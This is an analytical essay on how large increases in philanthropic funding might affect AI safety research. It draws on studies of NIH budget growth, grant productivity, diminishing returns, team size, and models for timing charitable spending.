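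Goolsbee also found that government spending harms employers who receive none of it. Computer manufacturers had to pay more for electrical engineers because defence contractors wanted the same people. AI safety nonprofits are in a similar position, because heavy spending by AI companies can raise the nonprofits' costs even when donors give nothing extra.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the American government's main funder of medical research. Between 1998 and 2003 its budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) studied how the increase affected people working in the field.

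The budget rose by 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, but by 66 per cent after adjusting for the price index for biomedical research, which rose faster. This implies that research became about 6 per cent more expensive relative to other goods over the five years. Immigration is one likely reason this price rise was modest. Much of the growth in postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate, came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. A field that can recruit from the whole world can hire more researchers for a given rise in pay than one that needs American citizens for defence work.

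The price index may understate the loss, because grants also became larger. The average new grant grew by 59 per cent between 1997 and 2003, while the number of new grants grew by 30 per cent. A larger grant may pay for another postdoc and better equipment, or for doing the same project less frugally.

It is unclear how much additional science the money bought. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a finding that American biomedical publications grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine received a growing share of the nation's basic research budget, but their share of American scientific articles did not rise. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they also report no great surge of excellent work. They concede that they have no good way of knowing what would have happened without the doubling, and that the articles may have improved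 in quality. The episode is therefore weak evidence of the return on the money. The evidence on what happened to careers afterwards is much better.

From 2004 the government stopped increasing the budget by more than inflation. By 2007 it had lost 10.9 per cent of its value at research prices. These are the figures for new research projects:

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
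| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate at first attempt | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

Applications kept rising after the money stopped growing. Scientists who feared losing their laboratories sent in more proposals to improve their chances, and by 2007 the average successful applicant needed two proposals to win a grant. Scientists had less time left for research and for reviewing one another's proposals. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that the competition also encouraged safer projects. The success rate recovered to 19.2 per cent in 2007, partly because the NIH reduced existing grants to pay for new ones.

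Young scientists suffered most, because the doubling of the NIH's budget had created many temporary jobs but few permanent ones. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic posts, but only 20 to 30 per cent of those in the 2000s could expect to. Much of that decline came before the doubling, but Freeman and Van Reenen criticize the NIH for not using the money to reverse it.

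In their model, a boom can hurt newcomers even without a budget cut. A field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5 per cent of them each year needs 50 newcomers annually to stay the same size. To grow to 1,500 scientists within five years, it must take in between 150 and 170 a year, but after that it needs only 75. The number of openings falls by more than half, and people who began their training during the boom finish it in the slump.

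AI safety could have at least as hard a landing as biology did, because so much of its money depends on the share prices of two companies. Alignment researchers who lost their funding would suffer less than the biologists did, because they can often join an AI company at higher pay, while a biologist who loses a grant may have nowhere else to do similar work. But the field would still lose those researchers, possibly to capabilities research.

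### Winning a grant and losing one

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, examined all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH usually funds those that score well enough. Applicants just above the cutoff differ little from those just below it, so a large difference in what they publish afterwards is probably due to the grant. Jacob and Lefgren adjusted statistically for cases in which the NIH did not follow the scores.

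A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years. This was an increase of 7 per cent, so recipients would have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant. A simpler comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants produced a similar estimate. Freeman and Van Reenen, citing an earlier version of the study, add that the effect was larger for younger scientists.

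This return may be less terrible than it looks, because Jacob and Lefgren think that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. In that case, the study mostly compares people funded by different sources and provides little evidence about what happens to research without funding. If unsuccessful applicants typically recovered 80 per cent of the grant from other funders, the winners had only $340,000 more, and the additional paper cost $340,000 instead of $1.7 million. The other funders would then have had less to give to other researchers, whose lost research does not appear in the comparison. The study is better evidence about the value of one funder's decision than about that of the whole budget.

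A grant adds more research when the applicant could not have found the money elsewhere. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money in Manifund's table for 2025, so an organisation it turned down had few alternatives. Its expected share for 2026 is 54 per cent. As more large donors arrive, each will more often pay for work that another would have funded, so a typical grant will add less research. A professor of medicine who is refused a grant usually keeps a salary and a laboratory, but an independent safety researcher may have to stop. The effect per grant could therefore be larger in AI safety than Jacob and Lefgren found, at least for newcomers whom no other funder knows.

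### Lucky research areas and lucky football teams

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* by following whole research areas instead of individual scientists. Committees of specialists rank the grant applications in their own branch of science. Each NIH institute, which covers a group of diseases such as cancer, then combines rankings from many committees and funds its applications in order until its money runs out. Two research areas whose applications have similar scientific scores can therefore receive different amounts of money because of how those applications happen to rank against others.

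Azoulay and colleagues then traced the publications that the funding produced and counted the drug and biotechnology companies' patents that built on them. In the 2019 version, an extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents. About half of these patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for. The count depends on how one links patents to research, and some patents are worthless while others protect a major drug. Even so, the study is good evidence that funding an area produces work that would not otherwise have existed. The spread to other diseases is welcome in medicine, but in AI safety a similar spread could include uses that make systems more powerful.

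*The impact of money on science* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2019) uses college football to study research funding that arrives by chance. Successful teams bring American universities income from tickets, broadcasting and donations, and the universities give some of it to their researchers. Sportswriters vote on the best teams before and after each season, so the change in a team's votes shows how much its performance surprised them. The paper follows 40 universities over 27 seasons and compares each university's years of unexpected football success with its other years.

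A football season one standard deviation better than expected raised the university's own research spending by 2.4 per cent the following year, or about $1.9 million on average. It had almost no effect on federal grants, as one would expect if football caused the increase. The pay and number of professors did not change, and the money went on things like materials, software and research staff.

Spending 10 per cent more of a university's own money is estimated to produce between 1.7 and 2.8 per cent more articles, depending on which fields are counted. At average spending, that comes to roughly half a million dollars an article. The margin of error is wide, running from 0.5 to 5 per cent for the highest estimate. Including more of the applied fields lowered the estimate to 1.3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

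These effects are larger than they look, because universities' own money makes up only about a quarter of their research spending. A 10 per cent increase in it raises total spending by 2.4 per cent, so articles grew more or less in line with the whole budget. The estimate for patents is harder to accept as a general rule. Patent applications rose by about 12 per cent for the same 10 per cent increase, about five times as fast as total spending, and the margin of error runs from almost zero to 24 per cent. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that a patentable idea costs $2.59 million, but their figure leaves out the professors' salaries and the federal grants that supported the same laboratories. An early version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues put the cost at $4.35 million.

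Administrators told Tabakovic and Wollmann that spare funds often go to promising projects that have stalled for lack of money. This may explain why the football money was so much more productive than the NIH grants at the cutoff. The universities already had the professors, laboratories and ideas, and people there knew which projects needed money. An AI safety organisation is in a similar position if it has good researchers who are waiting for computing time or a research engineer, but not if it would first have to find the researchers. The football windfalls were also only a few per cent of a budget, so they are not evidence of what happens when a budget triples.

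### Moving scientists to new topics

Many people who might work on AI safety already do something else. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) measured how much money it takes to change what medical scientists study. Most of these scientists propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency also reserves money for particular topics and invites applications. Myers compared the scientists who applied with those who could have but didn't. He measured how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work, and accounted for scientists considering how many rivals would apply.

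Getting scientists to switch topics took a lot of money. A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in topic. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year, close to the average new NIH grant in 2003. The estimate comes from a model of how scientists weigh their chances, so it is less reliable than a direct comparison of winners and losers. The published version's abstract gives no figure, only "a substantial amount" of expected funding, which depends on the chance of winning as well as the size of the grant.

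Expensive moves can still be worthwhile. Myers found that the reserved money attracted more productive scientists, whose greater output might more than cover the extra cost. In the draft, directed and undirected research were about equal in costs and benefits.

A donor who wants established machine-learning professors to take up alignment should expect the same reluctance. They have students, equipment, reputations and half-finished papers in their current subject. Switching is easier for some, since a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks can turn to safety questions without learning new methods. Myers's figure applies least to people at the start of their careers. A doctoral student who has not chosen a topic has little to give up, but needs a supervisor who knows the field, and money cannot quickly increase the number of such supervisors.

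### The terms of a grant

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines whether the conditions attached to money change the research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, selects scientists rather than projects. It supports them for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants are typically shorter, pay for a project described in advance and are harder to renew if the project disappoints.

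The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s. Because the institute picks people who are already outstanding, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso chose a comparison group of NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than average NIH grantees. They gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the Hughes scientists', then compared how each group's output changed over time.

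The Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more articles than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more articles among the most cited 1 per cent. They also had more failures, with 35 per cent more articles that attracted fewer citations than any of their earlier work. This pattern fits the idea that they took more risks. Hughes scientists also moved further from their previous topics. Freedom led them to make a change that, in Myers's result, other scientists required a great deal of money to make.

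The study's main weakness is that the institute may be good at spotting people who are about to make a breakthrough. This would not show in their earlier records, so weighting could not correct for it. The appointment also brings prestige and generous funding, so the study cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effect of more money.

Much AI safety funding looks more like the NIH model, or comes in far smaller grants such as BlueDot's. Longer support might encourage bolder research, but the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose scientists with long publication records, which few people in AI safety have. Donors who expect very powerful AI within a few years may also be unwilling to wait through the early failures that the institute tolerates. They could try longer support more cautiously by giving people with a good record two or three years of secure funding.

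### Measuring output in a field without patents

AI safety donors want to lower the risk of extinction, which none of these studies measures. Fornaro found that public support for research had positive effects on company spending, innovation and productivity, but that the estimates became less certain for outcomes further removed from the funding. Productivity gains could also take a long time to appear. A lower risk of extinction is even further removed. A donor can be fairly confident that more money will produce more papers, much less confident that it will produce more useful methods, and can only guess how much those methods will reduce the risk.

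In the football study, Tabakovic and Wollmann partly addressed this problem by looking at what private companies paid to license universities' inventions, reasoning that nobody pays for worthless knowledge. Universities earned between 15 and 35 cents for each additional dollar of research spending, which is a minimum value for the work. The same test would mislead in AI safety. Companies will pay for alignment research that makes their products more reliable, but they have a reason to finance such work themselves, and it may help them build more powerful systems. Research on dangers that no customer has yet encountered would fail the test even if it were the most valuable work in the field. None of the studies covers policy work or advocacy, where output is even harder to count.

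The size of the increase also makes prediction harder. The NIH's budget took five years to double, while the donors in Manifund's table expect their total to more than triple in one. The number of people working on AI safety grew by about 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. If it grows at that rate again in 2026, commitments per person will more than double. Some of the extra money is for later years, and some will buy computing. The rest will go into higher pay or stay in organisations' bank accounts until they find people to hire.

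## Judging whether research becomes less productive as a field grows

Even if AI safety organisations find enough people to hire, each person may achieve less once the field is large. Three claims about this are easy to confuse: that total output falls, that output per dollar falls, and that the next dollar achieves less than the last. Suppose a field solves 100 problems a year on a budget of $100 million, and 150 on $200 million. Output per million dollars has fallen from 1 problem to 0.75, and the second $100 million bought only half as much as the first, but the field still solves 50 more problems a year. The extra money would have harmed research only if the total had dropped below 100, for instance because researchers missed good papers among many more weak ones.

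The average of 0.75 problems solved per million dollars would mislead a donor deciding on the next grant, because the field solved only 0.5 per million with the latest $100 million. Most studies still measure averages, because researchers can rarely observe the same field with two different budgets.

### Chips, crops and cancer

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress in several fields over decades. Their measure is:

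research productivity = yearly growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by dividing a growth rate by the effective number of researchers. The growth rate is that of whatever the research improves, such as crop yields. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of male graduates, so a pay rise for all graduates does not count as more research, but a pay rise for chip engineers alone does.

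The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, according to the working-paper version of Bloom and colleagues' study. By the end, each unit of effort therefore produced an eighteenth as much growth as at the start, a decline of 6.8 per cent a year. Their most cautious count of the companies' research still gives an eightfold decline. They found that research productivity also fell for most crops, and that it fell 41-fold for the American economy as a whole after the 1930s.

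These declines depend on measuring progress as a percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions why that should be the benchmark. By 2014, a year's growth added roughly 3 million times as many transistors to a chip as it had in 1971. Each researcher accounted for over 100,000 times as many added transistors. Bloom and colleagues accept that a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve would have been a more accurate title.

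For AI safety, the percentage measure would hide diminishing returns instead of exaggerating them. If the same number of researchers halves the remaining risk every five years, their productivity is constant by this measure. But the first halving, say from 8 to 4 per cent, removes twice as much risk as the second.

Falling productivity also did not make chip research a bad investment. Each 1 per cent improvement in chips lowered research productivity by only 0.2 per cent, compared with more than 3 per cent for the economy as a whole. Productivity fell quickly because companies expanded chip research so fast, and Bloom and colleagues think they did so because demand for better chips made it worthwhile.

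The study offers little evidence about sudden growth. Chip researchers used up the easier ideas over four decades, and nobody knows what they would have found if the companies had doubled their staff in a single year. Bloom and colleagues expect duplicated work and a shortage of talent to matter more when a field expands suddenly than when it grows gradually. As a check, they tried an assumption under which doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 68 per cent and tripling it raises output by 128 per cent. Economists disagree on the right figure, and some think doubling the number of researchers might more than double output because researchers help one another.

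### Crowded fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) offers the best support for the claim that a field's growth could reduce its total progress. Chu and Evans argue that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, and that new ideas compete with one another, so none gets enough attention to change the field.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" analyses 90 million papers from 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent received 8.6 per cent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 per cent. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers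 a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, which other researchers had designed to show whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. The formula is:

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, D is 0.2. The table shows the share of papers that scored in the top 5 per cent of the whole dataset. Multiplying this share by the size of the field gives a rough count of highly disruptive papers.

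| Papers in the field that year | Share that are highly disruptive | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers rises with the size of the field, although their share falls steeply. Between the first two rows, a field gains one highly disruptive paper for every 33 papers it adds, and between the last two, only one for every 375. So even these results show that extra papers achieve less, not that they do harm.

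The cause is also uncertain, because large fields are usually old ones. In a supplementary analysis, Chu and Evans found that a tenfold increase in papers had about the same effect on the stability of the ranking as 15 years of ageing. They could not rule out that a field first settles on a fruitful set of ideas and then grows because of them. A field can also progress while its ranking stays stable. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a method for measuring protein, has held its position since 1982, and the field has made enormous progress in that time.

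AI safety is still small by these standards. If the roughly 600 technical staff counted in 2025 each published two papers a year, they would produce 1,200 annually, near the top row of the table. But many of their readers must also keep up with the rest of machine learning, so crowding in that much larger field may hurt safety papers.

### Small and large teams

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans applied the disruption index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams more often produced disruptive work, and large teams more often developed existing ideas. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), recommended supporting both. Evans went further in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, advising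 funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely separate efforts, most of which would fail. If he is right, a megaproject may be a good way to develop a known approach to alignment but a poor way to find a new one.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that large teams appear less disruptive because of how the disruption index works. Large teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later author who cites the paper is to also cite something on the list, which lowers the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long for every team size, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty. They also designed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages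 the results. This index was better at picking out papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours, and it also favoured larger teams.

Wu had already defended the original finding with two colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) report that small teams keep their advantage after adjusting for the length of reference lists, the number of citations and the period. They add that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look better, because disruptive work by small teams may take a decade or more to gain recognition. Huang and Xie's results over thirty years answer the point about time, but the two groups still disagree about reference lists. Deleting references is a crude adjustment, since it also changes which later papers the index counts. The test against prizes somewhat strengthens Huang and Xie's case, although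 prizes go to work that has already become famous.

Neither side compares costs, though a paper by six people has to be much more valuable than a paper by two to justify the additional salaries. The dispute also weakens the table above, because reference lists grew longer over the same decades that fields grew. It does not affect Chu and Evans's findings about the concentration of citations, which do not use the index.

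### Many small grants or a few large ones

A funder can also ask whether to give more money to the same researchers or to add new ones. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who received grants from the same national council in 2002. They fitted this relationship:

impact = a × funding^b

If b is below one, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact. For the number of papers, b was about 0.4 in animal biology and ecology, so a grant twice as large was associated with only 32 per cent more papers. In chemistry, b was 0.84. For citations, b ranged from 0.73 to 1.14, and no value was statistically distinguishable from one, so citations per dollar may not fall at all as grants grow.

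Dividing the money also produced more highly cited work. The best paper from one well-funded researcher received on average 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair who each had half as much money. A pair has two chances of success, and success varied greatly between researchers with the same funding. Researchers whose grants increased from one period to the next did not, on average, publish more.

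Citations may have missed some of the most original work. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, note that novel papers tend to appear in less prominent journals and take longer to be cited, so they instead counted "emerging keywords", medical subject terms whose use was growing unusually fast. Among more than 180,000 Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences, larger grants were generally associated with more of these keywords per scientist. But grants of less than 5 million yen a year, roughly $45,000 at typical exchange rates of the period, produced the most per yen.

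That calculation favours small grants almost automatically, because it takes everything a scientist published in the six years after the grant began, including work they would have done without it, and divides it by the size of the grant. A very small grant to a professor who already publishes a lot would therefore look highly productive.

Salaries create a similar problem in both countries, because the grants covered expenses such as materials and assistants but not the lead scientist's salary. Suppose a professor costs a university $100,000 a year and has a $30,000 grant. If b is 0.4, doubling the grant to $60,000 raises output by 32 per cent. Output per grant dollar falls, but total costs rise by only 23 per cent, so output per dollar of total cost improves. AI safety donors often pay the researcher's salary as well, so the case for very small grants is weaker for them than these studies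 suggest.

Some research also needs a minimum scale. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* presents the case for concentrating money on shared facilities such as supercomputers, and on groups large enough for their members to learn from one another. Ten safety researchers who each have a tenth of a computing cluster may be unable to run an experiment that one group with the whole cluster could finish in a week. The Canadian and Japanese studies mostly concern ordinary laboratory work, so they are stronger evidence for spreading small grants widely than they are against buying a cluster.

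### Logarithmic returns

Donors often have to decide before anyone has studied the field in question. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, worked out what they should expect when they hardly know how hard a problem is. He assumes that the problem has a fixed difficulty, and that researchers solve it once they have spent that amount. If a donor is unsure even whether the cost is closer to $10 million or $10 billion, it is reasonable to treat each doubling within that range as equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then:

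ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Here x is the lowest plausible cost and y is the highest. If x is $10 million and y is $10 billion, each doubling of total spending adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field, which contains many problems, should behave in much the same way. Imagine ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest would spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. These returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of progress. Researchers seldom know in advance which problems are easy, but he finds a similar pattern, with a slightly gentler decline, if they work on all of them at once.

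If returns to yearly spending are logarithmic, going from $200 million to $400 million a year produces as much progress as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. The second increase costs ten times as much, so each added dollar produces a tenth as much progress.

Cotton-Barratt's rule, however, concerns all the resources a field has ever received, not its annual budget. Suppose a field has already spent $2 billion and could now spend either $200 million or $2 billion a year. After one year, the next dollar would achieve about 55 per cent as much with the larger budget as with the smaller one. After ten years, it would achieve about 18 per cent as much. A short burst of spending therefore reduces the value of the next dollar much less than a permanent increase does.

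Some historical data fit the rule. Cotton-Barratt points out that if returns are logarithmic, exponentially growing resources should produce steady progress. New drug approvals in the United States have roughly followed this pattern. Computer chips have too, if progress is counted in doublings. Companies achieved one doubling every two years while their research effort grew 18-fold.

The rule is a starting point for people who know little, and specific knowledge should override it. Doubling the budget for a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing, because neither sum pays for large trials and distribution, but doubling it from $1 billion to $2 billion might achieve much more. The argument for whole fields also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If alignment depends on one decisive idea, the model of a single problem fits better. In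 that model, if $2 billion has not solved the problem in the example above, the next dollar is worth about a quarter of what it was worth after $200 million had failed. It is worth a quarter instead of a tenth because the failure rules out the cheaper solutions, which makes the remaining ones more likely.

### Rising returns in a young field

Cotton-Barratt expects returns in a new field to fall more slowly than his rule predicts. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with its square root in young ones. Square-root returns still diminish, but a tenfold increase in budget cuts the value of the next dollar to about a third, rather than to a tenth as with logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of leading contributors measures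 progress.

Returns to cancer research may have risen for a time before they fell. Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved by better survival by the number of scientific publications about cancer. This ratio rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then began to fall. By 2006, there was just over one year of life saved per 100,000 people for each publication about a clinical trial, down from more than eight in 1985. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas become easier to find before they become harder to find. The ratio is a rough measure of research productivity, because research takes years to reach patients and survival also depends on earlier diagnosis.

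Shared tools are one way a young field could have rising returns. Suppose $10 million of software makes every safety researcher 10 per cent more productive. It adds the equivalent of 10 researchers to a field of 100, and 100 to a field of 1,000. Institutions such as journals and conferences can work similarly, since they cost a lot to start but little to extend to each additional researcher.

A newcomer takes up an experienced researcher's time this year but may supervise other newcomers a few years later. Output per person can therefore fall while a field expands, even if the expansion makes the field more productive later. While mentors are scarce, money that helps capable researchers become mentors is unusually valuable, but the scarcity does not show that returns on spending across the whole field have peaked.

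Other common indicators from AI safety don't settle the question either. Headcount measures only the input to research. The number of papers can rise because machine-learning researchers relabel existing work as safety research once donors offer money for it. A training programme whose graduates find safety jobs may have selected people who would have found them anyway, and getting a job doesn't show that someone has produced useful research. To measure research productivity, somebody would have to judge the value of the field's results at two different sizes and allow for advances in AI in between.

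How quickly returns diminish matters more when a donor has more to spend. Suppose that in 2025, when philanthropists gave roughly $570 million to AI safety, the next dollar did ten times as much good there as elsewhere. If returns to yearly spending are logarithmic, the next dollar still does three times as much good at the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, and the advantage disappears at $5.7 billion a year. If returns follow a square root, the advantage lasts until $57 billion a year. Ransohoff's lower estimate of new giving to all causes, $37 billion a year, falls between these two limits.

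## Deciding how fast to spend

If each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before, a donor with a very large sum has a reason to spread it over several years. Invested at 8 per cent a year, $100 million becomes $200 million in nine years. But by then the world may have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and safety research funded at that point may come too late to matter.

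Early spending can also make later spending more productive. In *Raid the Vault*, a writer from the Stupski Foundation, which pays out far more each year than American law requires, reports that organisations given more money early make better hires and run stronger campaigns later. This is a funder's impression of its own grants, but some preparation does take time. Poor households need a mobile phone to receive money from GiveDirectly, so in 2026 the charity began building a larger stock of phones in case donations surge, according to KSL. A similar step in AI safety would be to train mentors before the money for their students arrives.

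Donors who wait may learn which research works, and AI systems may later do some of that research for much less than it costs today. Early research can also go out of date. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guess that if AGI does not arrive until 2050, only 1 to 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. But donors who wait will learn little unless somebody else pays for research in the meantime.

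### Splitting a fund between two periods

Suppose a donor has a fund W to spend over two periods, and that returns in each period are logarithmic. First-period work always counts. Second-period work counts only with probability q, because AGI may have arrived by then. If the donor spends x in the first period and invests the rest at a return r, the expected progress is:

ln(x) + q × ln((1 + r) × (W − x))

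This is largest when a further dollar adds as much now as it would later, which happens when 1 ÷ x = q ÷ (W − x), or:

x = W ÷ (1 + q)

If q is one half, the donor should spend two thirds of the fund in the first period, or $60 million out of $90 million.

With logarithmic returns to spending, the investment return does not affect how much the donor should spend now. A higher investment return lets each saved dollar buy more research, but it also gives the donor more dollars in the second period, which makes each of them less valuable. These two effects cancel exactly. Cheaper research labour does not change the answer either. If AI makes every later dollar ten times as productive, the donor should still spend two thirds of the fund now.

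With square-root returns, which diminish more gently, the two effects no longer cancel. The best share to spend first is 1 ÷ (1 + q² × (1 + r)), which is 80 per cent if q is one half and savings earn nothing. If investment growth and AI labour together made a saved dollar ten times as productive, the best share would fall to 29 per cent. So the prospect of cheap AI researchers is a good reason to wait only if the field could use a great deal of their work before returns fell sharply.

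Splitting the fund between periods also makes sense only if there is a limit to how much each period can absorb. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, which counts a field's total spending to date, a donor whose q is one half should spend everything at once unless savings would more than double.

### When other donors are about to arrive

Now suppose that other donors will bring a sum F in the second period. The best first-period spending becomes:

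x = (W + F ÷ (1 + r)) ÷ (1 + q), up to the whole fund

If the fund holds $90 million, q is one half and investments earn nothing, an inflow of $30 million from others raises the donor's first-period spending from $60 million to $80 million. If the inflow will be $45 million or more, the donor should spend the whole fund now.

Jeff Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, applied this reasoning to small donors. Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity programme, expected Anthropic's employees to give large sums to the causes he supports once they could sell their shares. He imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 who could give it all now or half in each year. Giving the second $100,000 now would add 9 per cent to the charity's budget for this year, while waiting would add only 1 per cent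 to next year's. If returns are logarithmic, saving that money would be better only if it grew more than eightfold in a year. Kaufman thinks early donations are especially valuable when they prepare an organisation to use the later money.

He also wrote that he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, took years to go public, or had employees who preferred other causes. Anthropic went public seven months before the median date a prediction market gave when he wrote. The employees' preferences remain uncertain, and his argument is weaker for groups such as PauseAI, which may receive little of the employees' money.

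Large funders can also remove the advantage of giving early by moving their own spending forward until a dollar does as much good this year as next. Small donors then gain nothing by hurrying. Alexander Berger said in the Asterisk conversation that Coefficient Giving was trying to spend faster because more money was coming, and he advised other donors with cash to do the same. But Coefficient can bring forward only the money it already has. If the new donors bring several times as much, early dollars will still do more good than later ones.

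For a donor too small to affect the totals, giving now can make sense even without a large increase in funding later. With logarithmic returns, that donor should save only if the field's later spending will be less than q × (1 + r) times its present spending. If q is one half and savings earn nothing, spending would have to fall from the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 to below $925 million to justify saving. But if the donor would save for only a year, q may be 0.9 or more, and a fall of a little over a tenth would justify it.

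### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer replaced the two periods with a continuous schedule. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder has three stocks that change over time: money M, research R and influence I. Research includes skilled people as well as knowledge. Influence is control over how others develop AI, whether through personal contacts or laws. With their best guesses filled in, the yearly changes are:

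change in M = r × M − x_R − x_I

change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

Here x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence. The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 mean that doubling a year's spending produces 1.23 times as much new research or 1.15 times as much new influence. Research loses 3 per cent of its value each year. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, for instance because a company where the funder has friends falls behind. The factor c shrinks as more people compete to influence AI developers. The return r starts at 20 per cent, because the movement's wealth had been growing quickly, and gradually falls to 8.5 per cent.

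Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. For each possible arrival year, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it goes well, and reduce the result by 2 per cent for each year of delay to allow for other catastrophes. The funder chooses the spending that maximises the sum over all years.

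The table shows the best average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Two cases appear as ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for them in different places.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
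| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent a year, and concluded that they should spend at least 5 per cent. Both the highest and the lowest spending rates occur when the problem is hard, because of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all. If AGI is decades away, the funder can let the money grow and reach it later.

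The gain over spending a constant 4 per cent a year is 39 per cent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but less than 2 per cent in the hard case with a 2050 median. Spending should be faster if the discount rate is higher or returns diminish more gently, and slower if the fund grows more slowly. A larger fund should also be spent at a higher rate. With ten times the starting money, the discounted chance of success rises from 0.32 to 0.67.

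These rates assume the funder knows roughly when AGI will come and how hard the problem is. Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random to find a rate that works well across many possibilities. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. He warned that he had run few simulations.

### What the model leaves out

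The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The starting fund of $4 billion was out of date within weeks. It came from an estimate that donors in effective altruism had $32.3 billion between them, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange then collapsed. Excluding his fortune, the movement's wealth had grown by about 6 or 7 per cent a year since 2015, instead of about 20.

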